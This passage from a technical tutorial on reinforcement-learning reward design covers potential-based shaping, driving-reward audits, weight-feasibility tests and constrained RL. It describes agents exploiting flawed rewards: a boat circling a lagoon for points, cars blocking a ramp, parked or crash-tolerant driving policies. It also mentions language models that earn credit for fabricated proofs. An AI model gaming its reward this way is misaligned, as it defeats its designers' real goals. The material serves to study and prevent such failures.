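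In a small task, the designer can therefore leave the reward alone and set the starting estimates instead. The equivalence also explains how a safe potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time, while optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments. The bicycle's potential of −w × distance is negative everywhere, although the optimal value at the start is 9.14. With w = 0.1, adding 10 to the potential of every state except the goal would raise the potential at the start from −1 to 9, close to the optimal value.

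The proof carries over to neural networks only with qualifications, but constants in the potential seem to matter there too. Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shifting the potential by a constant measurably improved deep reinforcement learning. Policy invariance cannot explain the improvement, since the shift leaves the best policy unchanged.

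### The potential at the end of an episode

If the final state has a nonzero potential, the last term of the sum does not cancel. Even a potential that is the same in every state can then change the best policy. Suppose Φ is −20 everywhere, including at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward is −19.8 + 20 = 0.2 per step. Circling forever gives a return of 20, while riding to the goal gives only 11.05. The shaping reward acts as a survival bonus, like the one that made the delivery robot wait.

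Setting the goal's potential to 0 fixes this. The last step then earns 20, and the shaping rewards add up to 20 for both policies. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) sets out this condition for every state where an episode can end. Bahrpeyma warns that a potential learned by a neural network won't meet it automatically, so the programmer has to impose it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition by keeping nonzero potentials in final states, because they give the agent a lasting incentive to move towards promising areas. The aim is faster learning, even if this changes the best policy.

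### The boat in the lagoon

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the original reward favours, even when that behaviour is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced closely enough.

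The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average. That was also more than anyone could score by completing the course normally, so by the return-comparison test the fault is in the reward.

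DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. If the targets had been extra guidance on top of a reward for finishing, replacing their bonuses with differences in potential would have made racing the best policy again. In OpenAI's account, however, the targets were the game's own score. Adding differences in potential to that score, or multiplying it by a constant, would have left circling the lagoon as the best policy. The reward needed to measure something else, such as completing the course. Distance along the course could then have served as a potential.

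OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It cautioned that the last approach could generalize badly. For example, an agent trained on racing games with small penalties for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant when the stakes are higher.

### Learned potentials and language models

Designers no longer have to write the potential by hand. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential with help from a vision-language model and keeps improving that potential during training. The model's mistaken judgements may slow learning but should not change the best policy.

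A potential that changes during training needs more care. The paper relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that the cancellation still works if the program uses the potential current at each moment:

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Bahrpeyma points out that when an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again, the terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential of s′ but keeps the old one for s. Using the newest potential for both restores the form, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing. If the potential also depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee covers a larger system made up of the agent and its environment, and does not automatically apply to the original task.

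Shaping suits language model training because the model often gets a reward only after it has finished an answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a potential over the history of an interaction, so each turn can receive its own reward. The method requires matching discount factors and a final potential of zero. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model that predicts output length as the potential, which would give feedback on each token (a word or piece of a word). The paper recommends training this predictor beforehand and keeping it fixed, because the standard guarantee does not apply directly if the predictor changes along with the policy.

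*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in an estimate of how well the model would do if it answered immediately. This reward has the form of a potential difference with γ = 1. But TACO uses GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt and rescales the rewards within that group. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to argue that its reward is sound, but doesn't claim that the theorem's guarantee covers the whole method.

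Shaping of this kind can help only if the algorithm learns from the rewards for individual steps. If it adds them up over a whole answer first, then with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the total is −Φ(prompt). This is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a bonus that does not disappear in this way. Its potential is a score for the quality of the model's reasoning, set to zero for the prompt. The differences then add up to the finished response's score, which varies between responses. This is the leftover term that a final potential of zero would remove, so telescoping alone cannot support the paper's claim. If two answers are equally correct and both receive the bonus, the one with the higher reasoning score earns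 more, although their original rewards were equal.

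## Testing whether any weights would do in driving and traffic rewards

Many published rewards for self-driving cars contain shaping terms, usually without the potential-based form that would make them harmless. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in 13 of them. The shaping terms rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, or penalized them for leaving the centre of the lane. The behaviour these terms encourage usually goes with good driving but can work against it. For example, a car penalized for every lane change has a reason to stay beside an erratic driver.

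Reward terms like these are still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car can collect in full by staying parked.

### Eight checks on a reward

Looking for unsafe shaping is the first of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose, most of which require no training:

1. Look for shaping terms that might change the best policy.
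2. Take two drives that people would agree on, and check that the better one has the higher return.
3. Work out how much risk of a crash the reward makes worthwhile.
4. If trained agents keep misbehaving in the same way, check whether the misbehaviour raises their return.
5. Look for outcomes that matter but are missing from the reward.
6. Look for outcomes that two terms both count.
7. Ask whether the designer tuned the reward by trial and error.
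8. Check that the published description of the task is complete.

Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing the others is only a warning. The warnings were common. Of the ten papers the researchers studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and termination conditions. Eight teams explained how they designed their reward, and all eight wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

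For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashes had the higher return under seven of those nine.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, in Knox and colleagues' account, subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns about 501 points, and a parked car earns 0. The penalty weight would have to be about 25 million times larger for the parked car to score higher.

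The papers did not always give speeds and route lengths, so some of these estimates use assumed values. The estimates also leave out discounting, unlike the return-comparison test, because the researchers were judging the task as specified rather than a particular learner.

### Kilometres per crash

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. The third check measures how strongly those two discourage crashes by finding the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

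Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses C points if it crashes, which always happens halfway. A safe trip returns 10, a crash returns 5 − C and staying parked returns 0. If the car completes a fraction p of its trips safely, driving and parking tie when

10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0

which gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10. This is the number of safe trips per crash. Those trips cover C − 5 kilometres, and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 more, so the tie comes at one crash every C kilometres. With C = 100, there are 9.5 safe trips per crash, or 95 km plus the final 5. Driving beats parking for any car that crashes less often than once per 100 km. If C is below 5, even a certain crash beats parking.

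Here are the estimated returns for four of the rewards in the review.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe trip | Km per crash at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | No tie: crashing beats parking |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | No tie: crashing beats parking |
| Turn at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

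(The crash return in the last row follows from the reward's formula. The review prints −515.71, but its own result of 1.02 km requires the larger loss.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile at about 2,000 times that rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

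The tie doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. With C = 100, a safe trip returns 10 and a crash returns −95, so a car that can avoid crashing without losing progress should do so. The penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress. If slowing down means the car covers 0.1 km less before a time limit, it raises the average return only if it prevents more than one crash per 1,000 trips.

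*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a similarly mild penalty. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, after which it can carry on. An agent that hits one car on the way to its goal still scores 0.25, which is more than an agent that never moves. Ignoring discounting, driving scores higher than standing still as long as the agent averages fewer than 1.33 collisions per completed trip.

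Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the agent as an input, because they want a varied population of drivers. The largest penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2 points, the same as the reward for eight waypoints. A low penalty may be deliberate in a simulation that needs reckless drivers as well as careful ones.

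### A correct weight that keeps the car parked

The crash penalty C in the 10 km example has a correct value, but it is very large. By Knox and colleagues' figures, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. They assumed that alcohol multiplied the risk by 37, so the sober teenager would crash roughly once every 75,000 km. To make driving worthwhile only for a car at least that safe, C would have to be 75,000.

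A car that has just started learning might crash every kilometre. With C = 75,000, each kilometre then returns −74,999 on average, so the car learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. Even if it improved to one crash per 10,000 km, it would still lose 6.5 points per kilometre and score better by staying parked.

Yet the reward ranks these behaviours correctly, and the failure is in the learning. A car that crashes once every 150,000 km earns 0.5 points per kilometre, so good driving scores higher than parking, which scores higher than bad driving. Reducing C to 10 might get the car moving, but if that penalty were permanent, a car that crashed every 20 km would also score better than a parked one.

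Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating a lower crash penalty as temporary shaping. For the second option, the designer fixes the true penalty first, begins training with a much smaller one, and raises it as the car improves until it reaches the true value and the shaping is gone. In the 10 km example, driving earns more reward than parking only while the crash penalty C is below the number of kilometres the car currently drives per crash, so a car that crashes every 10 km needs a penalty below 10.

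They did not test this on a car, and listed training with stricter rewards as future work. The experiment in which MacGlashan and colleagues raised the walker's falling penalty during training is encouraging, but its task was much easier.

A parked car can also result from a reward that no penalty weight could fix. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its driving system with agents that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. One agent, trained with the standard algorithm PPO, learned to drive at close to zero speed. Under this reward, a parked car and a perfect trip both return 0, whatever the size of the penalty. The reward needs another term, such as one for progress, to distinguish them.

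### The weight-feasibility test

A missing term is easy to spot when the reward has only one term. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a driving reward with nine terms, which leaves eight relative weights to set. A designer cannot search every combination of weights by training agents, but can test them all at once against a list of judgements about which behaviour is better.

For a behaviour A, let f(A) be the list of totals for each measured quantity, such as kilometres driven and hard stops, discounted and averaged as in the return-comparison test. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the return is the same weighted sum of these totals:

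w·f(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + wₖfₖ(A)

The judgement "A is better than B" therefore requires

w·(f(A) − f(B)) > 0

It helps to measure every quantity so that more is better, for example by counting crashes as negative numbers. The weights then only need to be zero or positive.

Suppose a reward adds 1 for each kilometre driven and subtracts C for each crash, with no other terms. A parked car scores 0. If people prefer it to a car that crashes every 50,000 km, then 50,000 − C must be below 0, so C must be above 50,000. If they also prefer a car that crashes every 200,000 km to the parked one, then 200,000 − C must be above 0, so C must be below 200,000. Any value between these bounds satisfies both preferences, so tuning can work.

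With more weights, a linear program can do the search. This is a standard calculation that maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and free software solves it quickly. Write dⱼ for the difference f(A) − f(B) in judgement j, and ask the solver to

maximize m, subject to w·dⱼ ≥ m for every j, wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

The last condition only fixes the overall scale, which doesn't affect the best policy. If the largest possible m is above 0, the solver has found weights that satisfy every judgement. If it is 0 or below, no such weights exist, and the solver can also supply a proof. The proof is a set of nonnegative multipliers λⱼ, not all zero, for which the mixture

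λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₙdₙ

has no positive entry. To see why this rules out every set of weights, suppose some weights did satisfy all the judgements. Each w·dⱼ would be positive, so the same mixture of them would be positive too. But nonnegative weights multiplied by a list with no positive entry cannot give a positive total. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that either suitable weights or a proof of this kind always exists.

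As an example, suppose a reward counts minutes saved and hard stops avoided, and the designer collects two judgements from passengers.

| Judgement | Minutes saved | Hard stops avoided |
|---|---|---|
| On a motorway, arriving 2 minutes sooner is worth one extra hard stop | 2 | −1 |
| Near a school, avoiding one hard stop is worth arriving 3 minutes later | −3 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **0** |

The sum has no positive entry, so no weights can satisfy both judgements. A hard stop would have to weigh less than 2 minutes under the first and more than 3 minutes under the second. Counting hard stops near schools separately resolves the conflict. Weights of 1 for each minute, 1 for each hard stop on a motorway and 4 for each hard stop near a school then satisfy both judgements by a margin of 1.

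The multipliers also show which judgements conflict, since those with a multiplier of zero are not involved. There is always a proof of the conflict that uses no more judgements than the reward has weights. The designer should first reconsider the conflicting judgements, since people can be inconsistent. If the designer still agrees with them all, the form of the reward has to change.

A single preference between two behaviours can rule out every set of weights. Knox and colleagues describe one car that always stops halfway and another that reaches the destination on half its trips and never sets off on the rest. They would much rather use the second car, but both cars cover half the route on average. If the reward could only distinguish the cars by progress, no weight could separate them. A term for arriving would separate them, although Knox and colleagues caution that a yes-or-no term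 ignores how useful other drop-off points might be.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a simplified score can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark. It defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference, which is close to what the feasibility test checks.

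The test can show that the form must change, but not what the new form should be. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies a car's progress by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and other qualities. When the car drives badly, these factors shrink the reward for progress, but they can't make it negative. If the car crashes or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the return for that 3.2-second stretch is −5, regardless of its progress. Rewards from earlier stretches still count, so the designer should work out how many safe kilometres would make up for a crash.

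### Behaviours that nobody compared

A positive result from the feasibility test applies only to the behaviours on the list. Training may produce another behaviour that scores better than all of them, especially with more capable agents, which search more widely.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments. These covered road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on a separate reward that represented the real goal, which served as the task metric. They sorted the faults into three kinds:

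- **Wrong weights.** The reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for lane changes.
- **Wrong quantity.** The reward measures something else in place of what matters, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- **Too narrow a scope.** The reward measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time, such as traffic speed on motorways but not on the side streets where the congestion goes.

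The clearest case is the traffic controller, which ran a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers where a ramp joined a motorway. It was meant to keep commutes short, but was rewarded for average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, so motorway traffic no longer had to make room for them. Average speed rose because most of the cars were on the motorway, but the cars stuck on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

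*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms of both rewards in its version of this task. Each reward has three terms, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. Both include acceleration and the gap between cars. They differ only in that one uses speed and the other uses commute time, so the weights did not cause the problem.

Suppose the designer had run the feasibility test using only the behaviour of small networks. The list would not have included a blocked ramp, so the test could easily have found suitable weights. Once a larger network blocks the ramp, the designer can add the judgement that merging is better than blocking. Merging does worse on speed, so the reward can rank it higher only if it does better on acceleration or the gap between cars, and those terms have enough weight. If merging does no better on either, the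 reward's form has to change.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, the task metric fell as the network grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Fault in the reward | Cases | Task metric fell | Fell suddenly |
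|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewards that measured the wrong thing, or measured it too narrowly, did damage in four out of five cases, while rewards with wrong weights did damage in only one out of four. That fits the idea that tuning addresses the less dangerous fault, but nine hand-built examples cannot establish it. The count also depends on how the researchers made the agents more capable. The table lists one misweighted Atari reward as harmless because larger networks did not lower the task metric, even though longer training did.

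The networks were also small. Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour in the merging task was a policy with a single hidden layer of four units. The experiments show that a sudden change can happen, but not at what size to expect one in a modern system. Wang and colleagues argue that language models also exploit faulty rewards more as they become more capable, and they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

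Pan and colleagues found that the correlation between the training reward and the task metric was usually strong and positive even when training on the faulty reward did harm, so a designer cannot rely on it for early warning. They also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

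### Adding judgements after training

When the list of judgements is incomplete, designers can train an agent to do reasonably well under many possible rewards. Liu and colleagues train a policy against the least favourable reward that still has a chosen degree of correlation with the designer's reward. They measure this correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. One version of the method considers only rewards that put nonnegative weights on a known list of quantities, so it protects against wrong weights.

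In the pandemic task, the designer's reward covered infections, the severity of restrictions and how smoothly they changed. The real goal also included the political cost of restrictions, weighted as heavily as infections. When the researchers evaluated their policies on worst-case rewards that could include such missing quantities, the version limited to known quantities did worse than before, while the unrestricted version barely changed. Allowing for every possible weight on the listed quantities gave less protection when the list was incomplete.

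*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that collects new human preferences as training produces new behaviour. The method trains a policy on the current reward, has people compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction from their preferences. It adds the correction to the original reward and trains again. If a policy blocked the ramp, people would therefore soon compare it with one that merges.

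The correction changes the reward's form because a neural network calculates it from what happens on each step and can distinguish cases that the original terms could not. When people prefer the behaviour that the original reward ranked lower, the method favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one. The researchers chose this because many known failures come from rewarding some unwanted behaviour too highly.

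They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on a small gridworld about watering tomatoes. In all four, it ended up matching or beating every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy each time, and the method still compared well when the reference policy was random. In every task except traffic, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of repair.

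These results come from three training runs per setting. A simulation generated the preferences using the true reward, so no person had to judge a pandemic policy or 20 days of insulin doses. The researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

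## Constraints in place of penalties for a game character with three rules

The weight-feasibility test can show that suitable weights exist, but the designer still has to find weights that work in training. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly that search gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Working with the game company Ubisoft, they studied computer-controlled characters that should reach a destination while behaving in a certain way. In the main example, a character crosses a small arena to a goal tile under three rules. It must look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava at least 99% of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum at least 99% of the time.

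### Three sweeps of penalty weights

The researchers first wrote the rules as penalties:

r = task reward − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer. Each bracket is 1 on a step where the character breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward, and trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps.

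| Rules | Training runs | Runs that obeyed the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker rule hardly interferes with walking to the goal. All seven weights produced agents that obeyed it, and many of the weights between 0.1 and 2 also produced good navigation. Lava interferes much more, and most agents in the second sweep either broke a rule or navigated badly. The two good runs used weights of 0.1 and 2 in one case and 0.25 and 1 in the other. With seven values per weight, a fourth rule would have required 2,401 runs.

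### A limit for each rule

Roy and colleagues' alternative is to take the rules out of the sum and give each one a limit. A task of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The agent should

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every rule k

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Jₖ(π) is the expected amount of cost k, and dₖ is the limit on that cost. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return.

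A character that spends 0.5% of its time in lava still gains reward by cutting that to 0.4% if the penalty is fixed. If a limit of 1% replaces the penalty, the character gains nothing from that cut and can take a shortcut through the lava instead.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the return and the limits into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₖ(Jₖ(π) − dₖ)

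Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts automatically. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes L while adjusting the multipliers, which cannot go below 0, to minimize L. If a policy breaks the first rule, J₁ − d₁ is positive, so raising λ₁ can lower L without limit. If a policy respects every limit, no choice of multipliers can push L below J(π). The policy with the highest L under its worst multipliers is therefore the best feasible policy.

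In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on the reward r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₖcₖ, where each c is the cost on that step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. The limits drop out because they are constants and do not affect which policy is best.
2. Measure how much of each cost the agent now incurs, and update each multiplier:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Jₖ − dₖ))

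Here η is the step size. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the rule and falls while the agent has room to spare.

### Rules written as frequencies

The designer has to know what number to set for each limit. For an arbitrary cost, finding that number can take an experiment. Roy and colleagues cite a robotics study in which researchers first trained an agent without constraints to see how large the costs usually were.

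The researchers avoid this step by using only indicator costs, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average of these costs is a frequency, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes d = 0.01. A discounted total would be harder to read because the limit would depend on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, an endless series of 1s adds up to 10, so the same rule would need a limit of 0.1. With a factor of 0.99, the limit would be 1. The researchers therefore update the multipliers from a plain average over recent steps.

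Indicator costs can also require a behaviour instead of forbidding it. The designer only has to swap the 1s and 0s, and the term remains a penalty. A bonus for each step spent looking at the marker would give the character a reason to delay reaching the goal, just as a bonus of 1 per step made the delivery robot wait.

### One multiplier update

Suppose all three multipliers are 0.5 and the agent has just taken 2,000 steps. It failed to look at the marker on 120 of them, stood in lava on 240 and was out of energy on 20. Roy and colleagues used the same limits, batch of 2,000 steps and step size of 0.03 in the arena.

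| Rule broken | Limit | Observed | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 × (−0.04) = −0.0012 | 0.4988 |
| In lava | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 × 0.11 = +0.0033 | 0.5033 |
| Out of energy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5000 |

For the next 2,000 steps, each step in lava reduces the agent's reward by 0.5033. If the agent keeps standing in lava 12% of the time, the multiplier reaches 0.83 after 100 updates.

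With a strict limit, the multiplier comes down much more slowly than it goes up. Even an agent that never touches lava is only 0.01 below the limit, so each update lowers the multiplier by 0.0003. Undoing those 100 updates would take 1,100 more, or 2.2 million steps, and the agent would be overcautious for much of that time. (Roy and colleagues' program passes the updates through an optimiser that rescales them, and it also normalises the multipliers, so its numbers would differ.)

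### Normalised multipliers and the bootstrap constraint

If the agent takes a long time to learn to obey a rule, the multiplier keeps growing and the policy updates grow with it. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by giving the agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

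Their remedy is to make the weights add up to 1. Each rule has an underlying number z, the task reward has a number a₀, and

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The task reward receives the remaining weight. One rule can still outweigh the task by any factor, because the ratio of their weights is exp(zₖ − a₀), but the total weight is fixed, which keeps the updates a reasonable size. With this change, training on the impossible rule remained stable.

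Dividing a fixed total weight between the task reward and the rules creates a new problem when there are many rules. If a₀ and two of the z's are 0 and the z for lava has risen to 3, lava gets 87% of the weight and the task reward gets 4%. The agent then learns to obey the rules but has almost no incentive to do the task.

The researchers therefore added a success constraint, which requires the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. An agent that stands still violates this constraint, so the constraint's multiplier rises like any other. But the success constraint alone gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal, whereas the task reward includes a shaping reward for getting closer. So the researchers weight the task reward by the success constraint's multiplier whenever that is larger than the task reward's own weight. They call this a bootstrap constraint.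 If the success constraint's z has also reached 3, the task reward gets a weight of 47% instead of 2%.

### How the constrained agents did

Roy and colleagues tested five rules in the arena, adding a speed limit and a rule that the character must spend at least 60% of its time on the ground. They averaged their results over five training runs.

Agents given any one of the five rules learned to obey it and reach the goal within 3 million steps. Agents given all five obeyed the rules but failed the task entirely, even after 10 million steps. This is the same kind of degenerate policy as the parked car, and it arose even though the constraints had no hand-set penalty weights. Adding the success constraint produced agents that obeyed all five rules and reached the goal. Making it a bootstrap constraint gave the best results, with much faster progress on the task. The same additions worked with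 a second learning algorithm.

The researchers then moved to a much larger map with uneven ground, buildings and pads that throw the character into the air. Training took up to 50 million steps, but the agent completed the task while obeying four rules.

One constrained run in the arena used 10 million steps, while the failed three-rule sweep used about 1 billion. The comparison is not quite fair to penalties, though, because each run in the sweep lasted only 3 million steps, less than a third as long as the five-rule runs, and had no counterpart to the success constraint. The constrained agents also failed without that constraint, so some of the improvement may have come from rewarding success more heavily.

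### What the failed sweep leaves open

The sweep shows that good weights are rare, but they may still exist. It tested only seven values per weight, and a good combination could lie between them. With two rules, the grid contained only two good combinations, so adding a third rule could easily have shrunk the good region until the grid missed it. Some tasks, such as the patrol task in the next section, can't be taught with any fixed weights, but the 343 failed combinations don't prove that this task is one of them.

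The sweep also does not show that the rewards were at fault, because some of the 343 rewards may have favoured good behaviour that the agents never found. The return-comparison test could check this for each reward, using a successful constrained policy as the example of the intended behaviour.

The case for constraints holds whether good weights do not exist, are hard to find, or exist but fail to train the agent, because the designer still has to get the character to follow the rules.

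### Fixed penalties and learned ones on simulated robots

Earlier experiments with a single rule also compared fixed penalties with ones the algorithm sets. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. They tried fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. At 1, the robot ignored the penalty, and its violations of the rule were enormous. At 5, it avoided the penalty but never learned to earn any reward.

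The researchers' own method solves a small optimisation problem at each policy update to set a new penalty weight, and it kept the cost close to the limit. But they tried no fixed weights between 1 and 5, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. The experiment still shows that behaviour can change abruptly when a designer adjusts a weight by a factor of five.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used a learned Lagrange multiplier on six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25% to spare the motors. They compared the multiplier with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows the fixed weight of 0.1 beside the learned multiplier.

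| Robot | Torque, fixed | Reward, fixed | Torque, learned | Reward, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

The same weight of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward, and worked about as well for the ant as the learned multiplier did. A weight that works for one robot therefore can't be relied on for another. With the multiplier, three of the six robots finished within the limit and the other three slightly above it.

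With no penalty (a weight of 0), the walker averaged 24.6% torque, which is within the limit, and earned a reward of 3,364, more than five times as much as with the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the walker as an exception and call the comparison on the hopper unclear. The four fixed weights were also far apart, so a finer search would probably have found better ones for some robots.

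The humanoid used more torque with a penalty weight of 100 (30.5%) than with no penalty (28.6%), and its reward fell from 617 to 119. This is possibly because falling over ends the episode and stops the penalties, so a large penalty gives the robot a reason to fall early, as happened with the delivery robot that stepped into the stairwell. A limit on average torque does not reward short episodes in this way, but a penalty summed over the episode can, even when its weight is a multiplier.

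Tessler and colleagues also point out that a large fixed penalty can overwhelm the reward early in training. MacGlashan and colleagues raised their walker's falling penalty gradually to avoid this problem. A multiplier that starts at 0 also increases the penalty gradually, but without a hand-chosen schedule.

### A Lagrangian is still a weighted sum

At any moment, an agent trained with multipliers maximises the task reward minus weighted costs, as in the sweeps. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes this explicit. If the multiplier's step size is 0, the multiplier never changes and the method is a fixed penalty.

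With any other step size, the weight changes in response to the agent's behavior. No fixed setting of the original weights can reproduce that, so replacing a penalty with a constraint counts as a change of form. It also lets the designer set a limit on time in lava directly, while the algorithm searches for the weight on lava relative to progress that meets the limit. With a penalty, the designer chooses that weight and accepts whatever time in lava results.

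Ramirez and colleagues use a small example to show that a moving weight can reach solutions that a fixed one cannot. The problem is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty c, we instead minimise cos x + c sin x. Any c below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives 0°, where cos x is largest. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives 30°. The Lagrangian method finds the right angle at all eight limits the researchers tried, but it never settles unless the program damps the multiplier's movements.

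Constraints also make it easier to hold designers accountable for relaxing a rule. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule but looks like ordinary tuning. When a designer raises a limit from 1% to 3%, the change is explicit, and anyone can check whether the finished agent stays within the new limit.

### What still needs tuning

Constraints replace penalty weights with limits and step sizes, which designers also have to choose. Ramirez and colleagues compared tuning penalty weights with tuning step sizes on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

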